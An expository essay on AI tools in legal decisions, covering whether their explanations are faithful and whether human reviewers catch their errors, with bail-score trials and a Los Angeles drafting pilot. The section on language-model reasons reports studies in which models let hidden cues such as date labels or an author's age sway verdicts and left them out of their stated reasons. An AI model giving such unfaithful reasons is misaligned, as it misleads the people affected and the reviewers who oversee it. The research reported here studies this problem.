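Kapoor and colleagues, like Surden, ask whether a task has a clear right answer. They also ask whether the software can see everything relevant to that answer. Sorting requests for legal help by area of law does well on both criteria, since lawyers can label the requests and the software reads the same words they do. Drafting a legal argument has no single right answer. Whether a defendant reoffends will eventually have a clear answer, but much of what determines it, such as his intentions or the help he gets next month, is not in the data.

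A high exam score is weak evidence of how well a tool does legal work. A bar exam tests knowledge of law that textbooks repeat thousands of times, and its questions differ from the work lawyers do for clients. Kapoor and colleagues would prefer tests that legal experts design around real work, along with studies of how people use the tools in practice. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, so a tool that works for the developer who wrote the prompts may do worse for a tenant who describes her case in her own words.

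Kapoor and colleagues' example of a suitable use is software that the United States Social Security Administration runs to find mistakes in draft benefits decisions, such as a refusal that never addresses one of the claimant's medical complaints. The software needs only the claim and the draft to find that mistake, and an official can confirm it in minutes. Kapoor and colleagues would still use such software for recommendations rather than binding decisions, and would keep a thorough appeals process. They reject court forecasts even as final recommendations to a judge. They made this objection in early 2024, before the models in Posner and Saran's second experiment existed, but their main reason also applies to better models. Even a model that applies the law perfectly can't take account of facts missing from the documents it receives, such as an unrecorded conversation on a building site.

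## Whether the tools can explain their outputs

Even a tool that decides a case correctly may give the loser an explanation she cannot use. People who ask whether a tool can explain itself may want any of four things from the explanation:

1. It is faithful, meaning that it reports what in fact produced the output.
2. It relies on legally relevant grounds, such as a missed deadline.
3. It lets the loser contest the result by showing what she would have to disprove or change.
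4. It helps a supervisor notice when the output is wrong.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, an explanation could faithfully show that a forecaster relied on judges' surnames and still give no legal ground for the forecast. It is harder to notice when an explanation gives a legal ground that the forecaster did not use. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation can make a biased or arbitrary decision look principled.

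### One tenancy dispute explained in three ways

Suppose a tenant sues for the return of a $900 deposit. In this invented case, the law lets a landlord keep a deposit only if he sent a list of deductions within 30 days, the damage goes beyond ordinary wear, and it happened during the tenancy. If a tool dismisses her claim, the explanation she receives depends on the method the tool uses to generate it.

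| Method | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Rule trace | List sent within 30 days: yes, day 24. Damage beyond ordinary wear: yes, burn in carpet. Damage arose during tenancy: yes, not in move-in report. Claim dismissed. |
| Highlighted text | "burn", "carpet", "day 24", "Elm Street" |
| Language-model reasons | The landlord gave notice in time, and the photographs show damage well beyond ordinary wear. He was therefore entitled to keep the deposit. |

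The rule trace is the most useful to the tenant. If her records show that the list went out on day 34, she wins, because the landlord needed all three findings. She can't tell from the highlighted words whether "day 24" counted for or against her. But a supervisor who sees "Elm Street" highlighted might realize that the model is using the tenant's address, which has no legal relevance. The language model's paragraph reads most like a judgment, but it doesn't address when the damage happened, and she can't be sure from it that the address played no part.

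These are three of six common methods, which do differently on the four tests:

| Method | Faithful | Legal grounds | Lets the loser contest | Helps a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it lists every ground | Shows wrong facts, but not unlawful rules |
| Precedents | Only if the tool decided from them | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she reads the cases |
| Highlights and weights | Exact for a simple formula, approximate for a neural network | Often not | Rarely | No benefit found in a test with 61 people |
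| Legal factors first | For the reasoning, but not for how the tool found the factors | Yes | Yes | Probably, but little tested |
| Arguments added afterwards | No | Yes | In part | Only if argument and result conflict |
| Language-model reasons | Not reliably | Usually | In part | Uncertain |

### Rule traces and precedents

A rule trace is faithful because it lists the rules the program actually applied. Zeleznikow cites a 1986 program by Sergot and colleagues that applied the British Nationality Act and could show which rules led to each answer. He and Hunter criticised the program for treating the law as straightforward and unambiguous. A trace has the same weakness because it cannot show that a rule may be unlawful, which was the issue in dispute in Osman's case.

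A true reason can also be useless to the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact alone bars it. A language model that had the rules and the application gave only the assets as the reason for the refusal. The family could reduce its assets, apply again and be refused because of the home. An appeal would also fail if the family proved only that the agency had overvalued its savings.

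Whether one reason is enough therefore depends on how the rules combine. The tenant has to defeat only one of the three findings against her, while the family has to overcome every bar. Arunkumar V analysed seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid. In six of them, when a refusal had several grounds, correcting just one would almost never have changed the result. The figures come from every possible combination of facts in a simplified version of the rules, so they do not measure how often real applicants face the problem.

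Arunkumar V then had 20 language models explain such refusals. When a refusal had several grounds, the leading commercial models cited enough of them that addressing those grounds could change the result in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% for the weakest model. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct barely helped to identify inadequate explanations, because even those usually gave correct reasons. Asking for every applicable rule improved the results of all the open models that had room to improve. An office that already runs a rule-based program could avoid the problem by printing every ground directly from the rules.

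Some programs explain a result by citing precedents. Zeleznikow describes HYPO, an early program by Ashley that retrieved past cases, ranked them by how closely they matched the new one, and produced an argument, a reply and a rebuttal. The loser can answer a precedent by showing that her case is different. But the law does not define when two cases are similar, and Zeleznikow notes that judgments of similarity vary with a person's viewpoint and the result she wants. A list of precedents also does not show how the tool reached its result if the tool looked them up only after making the prediction by other means.

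### What a neural network can fail to learn

A neural network has no written rules to read, and its accuracy is a poor guide to which rules it has learned. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) tested this with artificial cases because they needed to know exactly which rules had produced each answer. One set concerned an invented benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. The benefit had six conditions, including the applicant's age and the distance to the hospital.

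After training on 2,400 cases, the networks were about 99% accurate. The researchers then tested them on cases where eligibility depended only on the distance condition, because every other condition was met. Accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. On the age condition, it was between 50% and 53%. The networks first scored well because ineligible applicants in the original kind of data failed about four of the six conditions on average, so a network could ignore two conditions and still reject almost all of them. When the researchers trained the simplest network on data in which each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition, it was about 86% accurate on both age and distance.

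The second experiment used real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage, reduced to ten yes-or-no facts. Networks trained on 500 cases were 98% to 99% accurate on ordinary test cases. Dutch law requires payment only if the wrongful act can be imputed to the defendant. In test cases where the act could not be imputed, the networks still predicted a duty to pay 87.5% of the time. This error disappeared or nearly disappeared when the training data covered every combination of facts, but no court has a decided case for every combination.

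Steging and colleagues' method can help developers find such gaps, though their results do not show how often real tools have them. Without looking inside the network, a developer can write test cases that meet every legal condition but one and check whether the tool decides them correctly. The method suits a pension rule better than a question such as whether a landlord acted reasonably, because someone first has to list the conditions. A supervisor can also use it to find which rule to check, but it does not explain to an individual applicant why she was refused.

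### Highlighted text and feature weights

The weights in a simple formula, such as the invented one for the contractor's claim, explain its result, because anyone could recalculate it with the late notice left out. In *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary*, Porębski classes such models as inherently interpretable if they are small enough to read. He notes that a decision tree with 10,000 nodes would be practically impossible to interpret, even though each step is simple.

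For neural networks, developers often use a separate method to estimate which inputs mattered. Porębski warns that these estimates are usually only approximate and can be unstable. Researchers test them by changing the text. For example, a model might predict an 80% chance that a court will find a violation. If it still predicts 75% when it is given only the passages the method highlighted, those passages were nearly sufficient for the prediction. If the figure falls to 30% when those passages are deleted, the model depended on them heavily. Faithful highlights should produce a small drop in the first test and a large drop in the second.

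Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, compared scores for highlighted text with a lawyer's opinion. They trained a model to predict violations in cases from the European Court of Human Rights and highlighted text with two methods, MaRC and ISR. On scales where higher is better, MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency, which measures how well the highlights alone support the prediction, and 0.78 for how much the prediction depended on them. Random highlighting scored 0.25 and 0.45.

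A legal expert then read the highlights from ten cases, all of which had ended in a violation. She found that the highlights neither supported that outcome nor were sufficient to reach it in seven cases for MaRC and nine for ISR. Many were fragments, such as "for the flat .", that cut off the legally important words. Another expert had marked whole paragraphs in the same cases by hand, and those selections were sufficient far more often.

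The percentages are rough because one expert judged only ten cases. The result could mean that the model relied on meaningless scraps of text, in which case the highlights were a useful warning, or that the methods cut up passages the model used as a whole. Namazov and colleagues also found that different measures of faithfulness ranked the methods differently, so a high score on one measure does not prove that a method is faithful.

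In a 2021 study that Zeleznikow reviews, Branting and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether highlights help people. They built their system from 16,024 disputes over internet domain names, such as a company's complaint that someone has registered its trademark as a web address. The system highlighted the text to which its network gave most weight. Among the 61 people tested, the highlights did not demonstrably make decisions faster or more accurate. A test of that size could miss a small benefit, and newer methods may do better, but the result is a reason to ask a supplier for a test with users before paying for highlights as a safeguard.

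### Finding the legal factors first

The same study also tried a two-stage design, which *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction* (Branting, 2020) explains in more detail. In the first stage, a set of models searches the text for 46 factual features, such as whether the domain name contains the whole trademark. The second stage uses those features to determine whether the legal conditions are met, such as whether the name is confusingly similar to the trademark.

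A two-stage tool can answer the questions that people without lawyers are likely to ask. Branting expects a claimant to want to know why her chance of success is so low and how she could raise it. The tool can show her that she never stated in her claim that the domain name contains her trademark. But Branting calls the research on legal decision tools "woefully deficient" in studies of what such people need, so this view of their needs remains a reasonable guess.

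The explanation is faithful only for the second stage. If the tool reports that it dismissed a claim because it found late notice, that is the actual reason for the dismissal, but the report doesn't explain how the tool classified the notice as late. A supervisor can at least check that finding against the file, and will need to, because mistakes add up. If a case depends on five factors and the tool identifies each correctly 95% of the time, it will get all five right in only about 77% of cases, assuming the errors are independent.

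Zeleznikow points out that Branting and colleagues gave no accuracy figures for this second system and left its use for justifying decisions to later work. In a 2023 study, Collenette and colleagues wrote the legal arguments for the right to a fair trial into a program. According to Zeleznikow, it gave the correct output in 29 of 30 cases, and lawyers responded well to the part that judges whether a case is admissible. That score covers only the program's results, not its explanations, and with only 30 cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to almost 100%.

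### Arguments composed after the result

Split Up, an Australian system from the 1990s that Zeleznikow helped build, estimated how a court would divide a divorcing couple's property. Its developers started with 400 family law cases and kept the 103 that concerned only property. Three people read each judgment and recorded 94 variables. Neural networks then learned how judges had weighed the factors.

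The networks could not explain the figure they produced, so a separate program generated an argument for it. The argument contained a claim, the facts behind it, the principle connecting the two, and a legal authority for the principle. In an invented example, the claim is that the wife should receive 60%, the fact is that she raised three children, and the principle is that raising children counts as a contribution. The authority is a section of the statute. The wife could use this argument to prepare her case, but it did not show how the networks had reached the figure, because the developers deliberately made the argument program independent of that process.

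The developers compared Split Up with eight specialist solicitors on three cases. In two, its predictions were compatible with the solicitors', and its explanations resembled theirs. In the third, paid staff had done all the housework. Split Up and four solicitors treated the spouses as having contributed equally to the home, while the other four solicitors gave most of the credit to the spouse who had no paid job. Three cases are too few to show much about accuracy. The resemblance shows only that Split Up's explanations were plausible. A separate program could have written equally plausible explanations for a network that had learned the wrong rule.

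Such an explanation can leave out cases that were removed from the training data. The developers removed cases that stopped the networks from learning, and family court judges later told them that these came from a "rogue judge" who often contradicted his colleagues. Removing them probably improved the predictions for everyone else. But a wife whose case went before that judge would have received a confident argument based on the practice of other judges.

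Branting objects that an explanation composed afterwards can mislead people about the basis of a decision and so deny them a fair process. Porębski would rule out such explanations in criminal law, where any doubt about how the tool works should favour the accused, but might accept them in civil cases. They are still useful to a supervisor, who has a reason to look at the case again if the argument program can find no good legal argument for the network's figure.

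### Reasons written by language models

A language model can produce a result and the reasons for it together, so the reasons appear to have led to the result. Several experiments have tested whether they did by adding an irrelevant cue that may influence the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises the early results. Turpin and colleagues found that models often relied on hidden cues without mentioning them. Chen and colleagues found the same in newer models that reason at length before they answer.

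*The Silent Judge* (2025) tested whether models that compare two pieces of writing cite what influenced their verdicts. Labelling one text as from 2025 and the other as from 1950 shifted GPT-4o's verdicts on creative writing by 16% in favour of the text labelled 2025. None of the models' justifications gave the label as a reason. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found a less uniform pattern. Models almost never mentioned an author's age, although it affected their verdicts, but a minority of them often cited the author's education as a factor. Neither study used legal cases, where models might behave differently because a judgment has a more fixed form.

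*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) reports a legal version of the test, run on seven open models. The researchers kept the facts of a human rights case the same and changed the article of the European Convention that the model had to apply. For example, a model might first have to decide whether prison staff violated a detainee's right to private life by reading his medical letters, and then whether the same conduct was torture or inhuman treatment. If the article matters to the model's reasoning, its verdict should often change.

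Across four kinds of legal task, the models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of their answers, but their verdicts changed much less reliably. On human rights cases and questions about United States Supreme Court opinions, between 30% and 77% of verdicts changed, depending on the model and the pair of questions. Some verdicts should have stayed the same, since a state may have violated both articles or neither. In the contract task, which asked what a confidentiality agreement required, the models changed their answers in only 50% to 67% of the cases where the correct answer changed.

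This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Each test gave a model only 30 cases, and just 12 in the last comparison. Changing the article also changes the question. If a model answers yes to both questions when only one answer should be yes, the cause may be an error in analyzing the contract rather than a disconnect between its reasons and its answer. The models answered only 58% to 77% of the contract questions correctly. None of the seven was a leading commercial model. Still, anyone who took a correct citation as proof that the model had applied the law would often have been wrong.

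Commercial models are also harder to check because providers can keep their reasoning hidden. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) notes that the provider of the closed model it studied charged for a large amount of reasoning that it never disclosed. A losing party could not compare that model's assessment with the reasoning that came before it.

Asking lawyers to rate the reasons does not solve this problem. For *Vichara* (2026), a system that predicts the outcomes of Indian appeals, three practising advocates rated 100 explanations for clarity, usefulness and how well they linked the facts to the result. This is a sensible test of whether lawyers can use the explanations. But the advocates saw only the case document, the prediction and the explanation, so they could not tell what had produced the prediction.

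### Why fluent reasons can satisfy a court

An appeal court normally asks whether the reasons for a decision state the law correctly, answer the losing party's main argument and fit the evidence. A fluent language model can write reasons that do all three, so a tool could satisfy a duty to give reasons even if those reasons don't reflect how it reached its decision.

This matters most in close cases. Suppose the photographs of the tenant's carpet could justify a finding of either damage or ordinary wear. If the tenant's surname leads the model to favour the landlord, the reasons will discuss the photographs and never mention her name. She would probably lose an appeal, because the reasons as written contain no error.

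An auditor could find the problem by running 1,000 tenancy files twice and changing only the surname. If the result changed in 30 of them, that alone would prove little, because Sadhu and colleagues found that merely rewording a question changed 14% to 23% of verdicts. But if 28 of the 30 changes went against tenants with the same kind of surname, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the auditor would have found a pattern that none of the 2,000 sets of reasons disclosed.

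### Whether judges' reasons are any more faithful

One reply is that courts accept the same thing from people, since judges may also decide first and justify it afterwards. Porębski points out that judges are legally expected to state their motives, but no one has to trace what happened in their brains.

Some evidence supports this reply. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) lists studies in which attractive defendants received milder outcomes and judges favoured members of their own ethnic group, and another in which a 10°F rise in temperature reduced favourable decisions by 6.55%. Judges are very unlikely to have given the weather as a reason, but these studies measured results and did not compare them with what the judges wrote. They suggest that irrelevant factors sway some decisions, but do not show how often a judge's stated reasons are the real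 ones. If the temperature figure is right, most of those decisions would have been the same on a cooler day.

Courts could reasonably ask more of software than of judges, even if judges' stated reasons were no more faithful than a model's. An auditor can rerun a case through a tool with only the surname changed, overnight and at little cost. Nobody can run that test on a judge, who would remember the first hearing. Courts accept judges' stated reasons partly because they cannot get better evidence of how a judge decided.

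Writing reasons can also change a judge's decision. If she cannot convincingly explain why the burn is more than ordinary wear, she can still find for the tenant. Split Up's argument program had no such effect on the networks' figures. A language model that reasons before it answers might correct itself in this way, and there is some evidence that reasoning makes explanations more useful. When Arunkumar V let four open models reason first, the share of their explanations that cited enough grounds for a different result rose from 40–77% to 89–99%. The models were explaining a decision that rules had already made, so the experiment does not show that writing reasons would improve a model's own verdicts.

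A judge's reasons also bind her to some extent, whatever led her to them. If she writes that a burn smaller than a coin is ordinary wear, the next tenant's lawyer will quote it to her, and she must follow it or explain why the new case is different. A tool's stated reason doesn't constrain its next output unless that reason helps produce the output. To test this without inspecting the software, an office could collect the rules that a tool gives as reasons in 200 decisions, write new cases to which those rules clearly apply, and count how often the tool follows them.

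## Whether human supervisors catch the tools' mistakes

If a tool's stated reasons may not be the real ones, the losing party depends on a supervisor to notice when the tool's output is wrong. But supervisors make mistakes too. Suppose a tool decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewing officer corrects 30 of these errors but also overturns 27 of the 900 correct decisions. That leaves 97 wrong decisions, 70 that she missed and 27 that she introduced. At ten minutes per claim, the review takes about 167 hours and reduces the number of errors by three.

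### When review reduces errors

Let e be the tool's error rate, c the share of its errors that the officer corrects, and s the share of its correct outputs that she spoils. After review, the error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

Without review it is simply e, so review helps only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s

The officer must correct more errors than she creates. A tool that errs in 10% of cases produces nine correct outputs for every error, so c must be more than nine times s. The officer in the example just meets this condition, because she corrects 30% of errors and spoils 3% of correct outputs. The same two rates give very different results with tools that err more or less often.

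| Tool's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Errors she creates | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 24 | 164 |
| 100 | 30 | 27 | 97 |
| 50 | 15 | About 29 | About 64 |

With the most accurate tool, the office would make fewer wrong decisions if nobody reviewed the outputs. In practice, the officer's rates would probably change with the tool. She might trust a better tool more and overturn fewer of its outputs, but its remaining errors might be harder to spot.

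This count gives every error the same weight. If all 30 corrected claims were wrongful refusals and all 27 new errors were small overpayments, most people would think the review was worthwhile.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on judges who use risk scores and offer a simple account of why supervisors correct some mistakes and introduce others. A judge sees the recorded facts the software uses, such as age and past convictions. She may also know something relevant that the data omit, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse, which can help her correct the tool. But noise, such as the defendant's manner or her own tiredness, can also lead her to overturn a correct output.

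### Judges who go their own way

In the months after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in 2011, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) describes. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways," which is nearly the opposite of the excessive reliance on risk scores that automation bias would cause.

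According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), release of low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the recommendations. A defendant who would previously have paid for release and now pays nothing adds to the 13-point figure but not to the 4-point increase.

People can ignore a tool's advice without catching its mistakes, and a study by Albright shows one way in which Kentucky's overrides were uneven. The score used from March 2011 ran from 0 to 24, and the state classed 0–5 points as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14 or more as high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's account of the study. Only low- and moderate-risk defendants received a recommendation for lenient bail. A person with 13 points is much like a person with 14, so Albright could compare cases on either side of that cutoff, before and after the recommendations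 began.

The recommendation gave the judge no information about the defendant beyond the score, yet it made lenient bail more common. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge faces less blame for having followed the official recommendation than for having released him on her own initiative. But judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk level on the score. Two people with equal scores may still differ in ways the judge can see, so the gap does not prove that each override was wrong. It does mean that a court should check who benefits from overrides as well as how many there are.

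Stevenson and Doleac found similar signs in Virginia, where judges use a score in sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that departures linked to a defendant's age, marital status or employment tended to be lenient, while those linked to race meant longer sentences for Black defendants. The score's influence on judges also shrank over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far shows no sign of over-reliance on risk scores. This is reassuring about American criminal judges, who are used to deciding for themselves, but less so about benefits officers under pressure to clear a queue. In Michigan's MiDAS system, 44% of the fraud findings that involved staff were wrong.

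### The Wisconsin trial

The best evidence on whether a score improves judges' decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly chose half of the county's first bail hearings and gave the judicial officer the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation based on it. In the other half, she decided without them. In each case she chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a person go without paying anything. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases from the interim data.

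| | Recommendation hidden from judge | Recommendation shown to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matches it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge is more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge is harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges who never saw the tool's recommendation matched it in about 70% of cases. Showing judges the recommendation raised agreement by fewer than six percentage points, to 75.5%. Most of that agreement would have occurred anyway, so the 75.5% alone doesn't show that judges were deferring to the tool.

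Measuring errors was harder, because nobody knows how a person who had to pay bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation still lets researchers compare the number of errors in the two halves of the trial. Suppose each half includes 400 people who would have behaved well on a signature bond. If judges gave one to 300 of them in the first half and 320 in the second, they demanded bail needlessly 20 fewer times in the second half. Researchers can work out that difference from the people given signature bonds, without knowing that the total was 400.

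Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in judges' error rates when the judges had the recommendation. The judges' overrides did not become more accurate either. An earlier paper on the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had found tentative signs that the score spared some women unnecessarily harsh decisions and made judges stricter with risky men. The later analysis found no significant effect for either sex.

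The final report reached much the same conclusion. Among people whom the tool rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, judges granted signature bonds in 45% of cases when they had the tool and 58% when they did not, so the tool did change some decisions. But 28% of all defendants in the group with the tool were involved in new criminal activity before their cases ended, against 27% in the other group. Missed hearings, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

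Danser and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The score was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If so, even a perfect judge with a perfect tool could have prevented few crimes by setting bail differently. The trial therefore shows that this tool did not help these judges, but it provides little evidence about whether judges would catch a more accurate tool's errors.

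Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following every recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail than the judges imposed, whether or not the judges saw the score. The recommendations called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges deciding alone set it in about 25%, so part of the problem may be where the county set the cut-offs rather than the score itself. Llama3, an open language model given the same facts about each person, was also harsher and less accurate than the judges.

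Whether the judge alone did better than the score alone depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed hearings, the judge was clearly better if a needless demand for bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a release that ends in a missed hearing. For new violent crime, the judge was clearly better even if a needless demand is only about a third as bad as a release that ends in violence. The score alone was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried. These estimates are less certain than the main result, because no defendant in the trial had bail set by the score alone, and the estimates come from about 40% of the trial's cases.

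### Whose overrides are right

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found judges' overrides much less successful in a different bail study, which, like the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues, relied on near-random assignment of cases to judges. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most chose which recommendations to override no better than chance. The remaining 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

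This doesn't necessarily contradict the Wisconsin result. Angelova and colleagues asked how the algorithm would have done if it had released as many people as each judge did, while the Wisconsin recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions. The two tools may also differ in quality.

The judges who beat the algorithm seem to have used the extra information in the file better. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address predicted little about misconduct. A court might want to let only the better judges override the tool, but that group includes only about six of the study's 62 judges. A court would need years of data to identify them reliably, and some of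 the six may have been lucky.

The New York study may help explain why overrides go wrong. Judges there tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to be too hard on low-risk people who faced a serious one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a model fitted to predict the judges' own decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. The model copied what the judges usually did but not their inconsistencies, which suggests that inconsistency caused a good part of their errors.

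Laboratory experiments with members of the public show a similar pattern. In a 2019 study by Green and Chen, people who saw an algorithm's risk estimate predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately than people who did not, but much less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect differed by race for high-risk defendants. Judges have more experience and information than these participants, though the 90% figure from Angelova and colleagues suggests that experience is not enough.

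### How a supervisor can protect a bad tool

Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse by legitimising flawed tools. If people cannot reliably correct an algorithm, requiring a person to approve its outputs provides little protection. But the requirement lets an agency adopt software that it might otherwise have had to prove safe, and gives the agency an official to blame when something goes wrong.

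*A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?* (Donohue, 2019) recounts how the defendant in Loomis, the Wisconsin case about COMPAS, objected that his score described groups of people rather than him. The court rejected this objection because the score only guided the discretion of a human decision-maker. The judge's presence thus helped to justify the use of the tool, but this argument works only if judges can tell when a group's average does not fit the defendant.

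If an agency used the same bad tool with no oversight, the people it misjudges would probably be worse off. That is a reason to keep human review, but it is not an objection to Green's remedy, which would require an agency to show that the tool is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before relying on either. An agency like the benefits office above would have to report that its reviewer removes three errors in 100, and few legislators would accept that as their main safeguard.

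### Drafts that arrive finished

Judges' readiness to ignore risk scores is weak evidence that they would resist a draft ruling, because a draft already contains the decision and the reasons, which a judge given only a score must still work out. Even a score can distort a judge's decision in two ways, according to Donohue. The judge may start from the score and adjust too little, or may focus on keeping dangerous people off the streets at the expense of other purposes of punishment, such as rehabilitation. A draft can narrow a judge's attention in the same way. If a draft in an eviction case discusses only whether the landlord gave proper notice, the judge may check the notice carefully and never ask whether the landlord had failed to repair the heating.

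CalMatters reports that in February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began piloting one such tool, Learned Hand, which combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. About half a dozen civil judges received access, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. The software summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings, and it can imitate a judge's style from writing samples. Judges must review and edit a draft before they adopt it.

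Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, fears that the draft will influence the judge before she has formed her own view. A judge outside the pilot similarly told the Los Angeles Times that the draft becomes "your reference point" even for a judge who does not adopt it. The court replies that research attorneys and law clerks have long helped judges with drafting, and Hochman agrees that a clerk's draft has the same effect. But a judge can ask clerks why they left out an argument, and over time learns which ones are careless. The company has not published results from its tests of accuracy and bias, so judges in Los Angeles have no comparable record for the software.

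The software makes some mistakes easier to find by checking each sentence of a draft against the cited cases and linking to them. This should help with invented citations like those in the Quebec award. But links can't show a judge what the draft left out, and a professional appearance doesn't help her decide how closely to read it. In the Polish procurement exam, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, legitimate-looking work contained errors such as the wrong judicial panels and a provision, Article 514(4), that does not exist.

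Shlomo Klapper, who founded the company and once clerked for a federal appeals court, recalls motions that sat on his desk for nearly a year because he did not have five spare hours to read them. This is a strong argument for help with summaries, but it also shows why review is difficult. A judge who reads the draft and clicks a few links may finish in 30 minutes, but checking the motion papers for what the draft missed will take most of the five hours. A judge who saves more time with the tool has therefore probably read less of the file.

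Accounts differ on how far the pilot has gone. The Los Angeles Times reported that judges had started using the tool, while a court spokesperson told CalMatters that testing involved only motions that judges had already decided. The contract, worth about $314,000, allows the tool to be used in live cases and on criminal motions to exclude evidence or challenge a conviction. The court's policy requires disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document. Because judges must edit every draft, a ruling that began in Learned Hand might never require disclosure.

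Tests on decided motions could answer Hochman's question. The court could give 200 old motions to judges who had not seen them, with a draft for half and without one for the rest. If the court deliberately put the wrong result in some of the drafts, it would learn how often a judge follows a bad draft when she would have decided correctly without it. Officials would not tell CalMatters in detail how they will decide whether the tool can safely be extended to criminal and family courts.

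The United States Senate investigated federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey for issuing decisions that were drafted with generative AI and contained serious factual errors, CalMatters reports. Federal judges have all the legal training and authority a supervisor could need, but these don't help if nobody checks the draft against the case file. The number of such cases is hard to estimate because a count can include only mistakes that somebody noticed. The researcher Damien Charlotin has recorded nearly 90 in California since August 2024, mostly involving lawyers or people representing themselves.

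### What a low override rate can hide

As with the AI Arbitrator's drafts, a low override rate alone can't show that a tool works, though an agency may report one as evidence. In the invented example below, officials in each of two offices review 1,000 outputs and override 20.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors | 20 | 200 |
| Errors corrected | 18 | 12 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 2 | 8 |
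| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors left | 4 | 196 |

The rate at which reviewers override a tool does not show whether they catch its mistakes. A low rate could come from a good tool with an attentive reviewer, or from a bad tool with a reviewer who approves almost everything. A high rate could come from a bad tool or from a reviewer who distrusts a good one.

Agreement rates from real courts have the same weakness. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool recommended release without conditions in 88% of them, so a judge who released everyone without conditions and never looked at the recommendation would have agreed with it 88% of the time. The Wisconsin trial could separate agreement from influence only because judges made half of their decisions without the recommendation.

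A manager could tell the two offices apart by slipping 50 outputs she knows are wrong into each reviewer's queue and stopping them before they take effect. At their existing rates, the reviewer in Office A would catch about 45 and the reviewer in Office B about three. The manager should also have someone else decide a random sample of ordinary cases from scratch, including both approved and overridden ones. The sample would show how often the tool is wrong and how many correct outputs the reviewer overrides, which the planted errors can't measure.

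### What makes supervision work

Feedback is one of the better-supported ways to improve a supervisor's decisions. Dressel and Farid's participants, who were about as accurate as COMPAS, received feedback after every answer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people were considerably less accurate in similar studies without it. This supports training reviewers on finished cases, including some that the tool is known to have got wrong. Most officials never get such feedback at work. A benefits officer, for example, learns that she wrongly approved a demand only if the claimant appeals. However, these experiments tested prediction rather than the ability to spot a tool's mistakes, and training pilots to resist automation bias has had mixed results.

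The time reviewers have also matters, although none of these court studies varied it. Research in other fields has found that people rely more on automated advice when they have more to do. An office could measure this effect at little expense by planting the same errors on quiet days and busy ones. If a reviewer caught 60% of them with 20 minutes per case and 15% with five, the office would know how many more errors she would miss if it cut her time.

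Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. If a tool errs once in 200 cases and a reviewer handles 40 a day, she will see about one real mistake in a five-day week and can easily stop looking. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned them of possible collisions. When the device failed to warn of one near the end, far fewer controllers noticed it than when they had worked without the device. Other studies have found that operators watch a system more closely when its reliability varies than when it stays constant. No court study described here tested planted errors, so their value in legal work is a reasonable guess.

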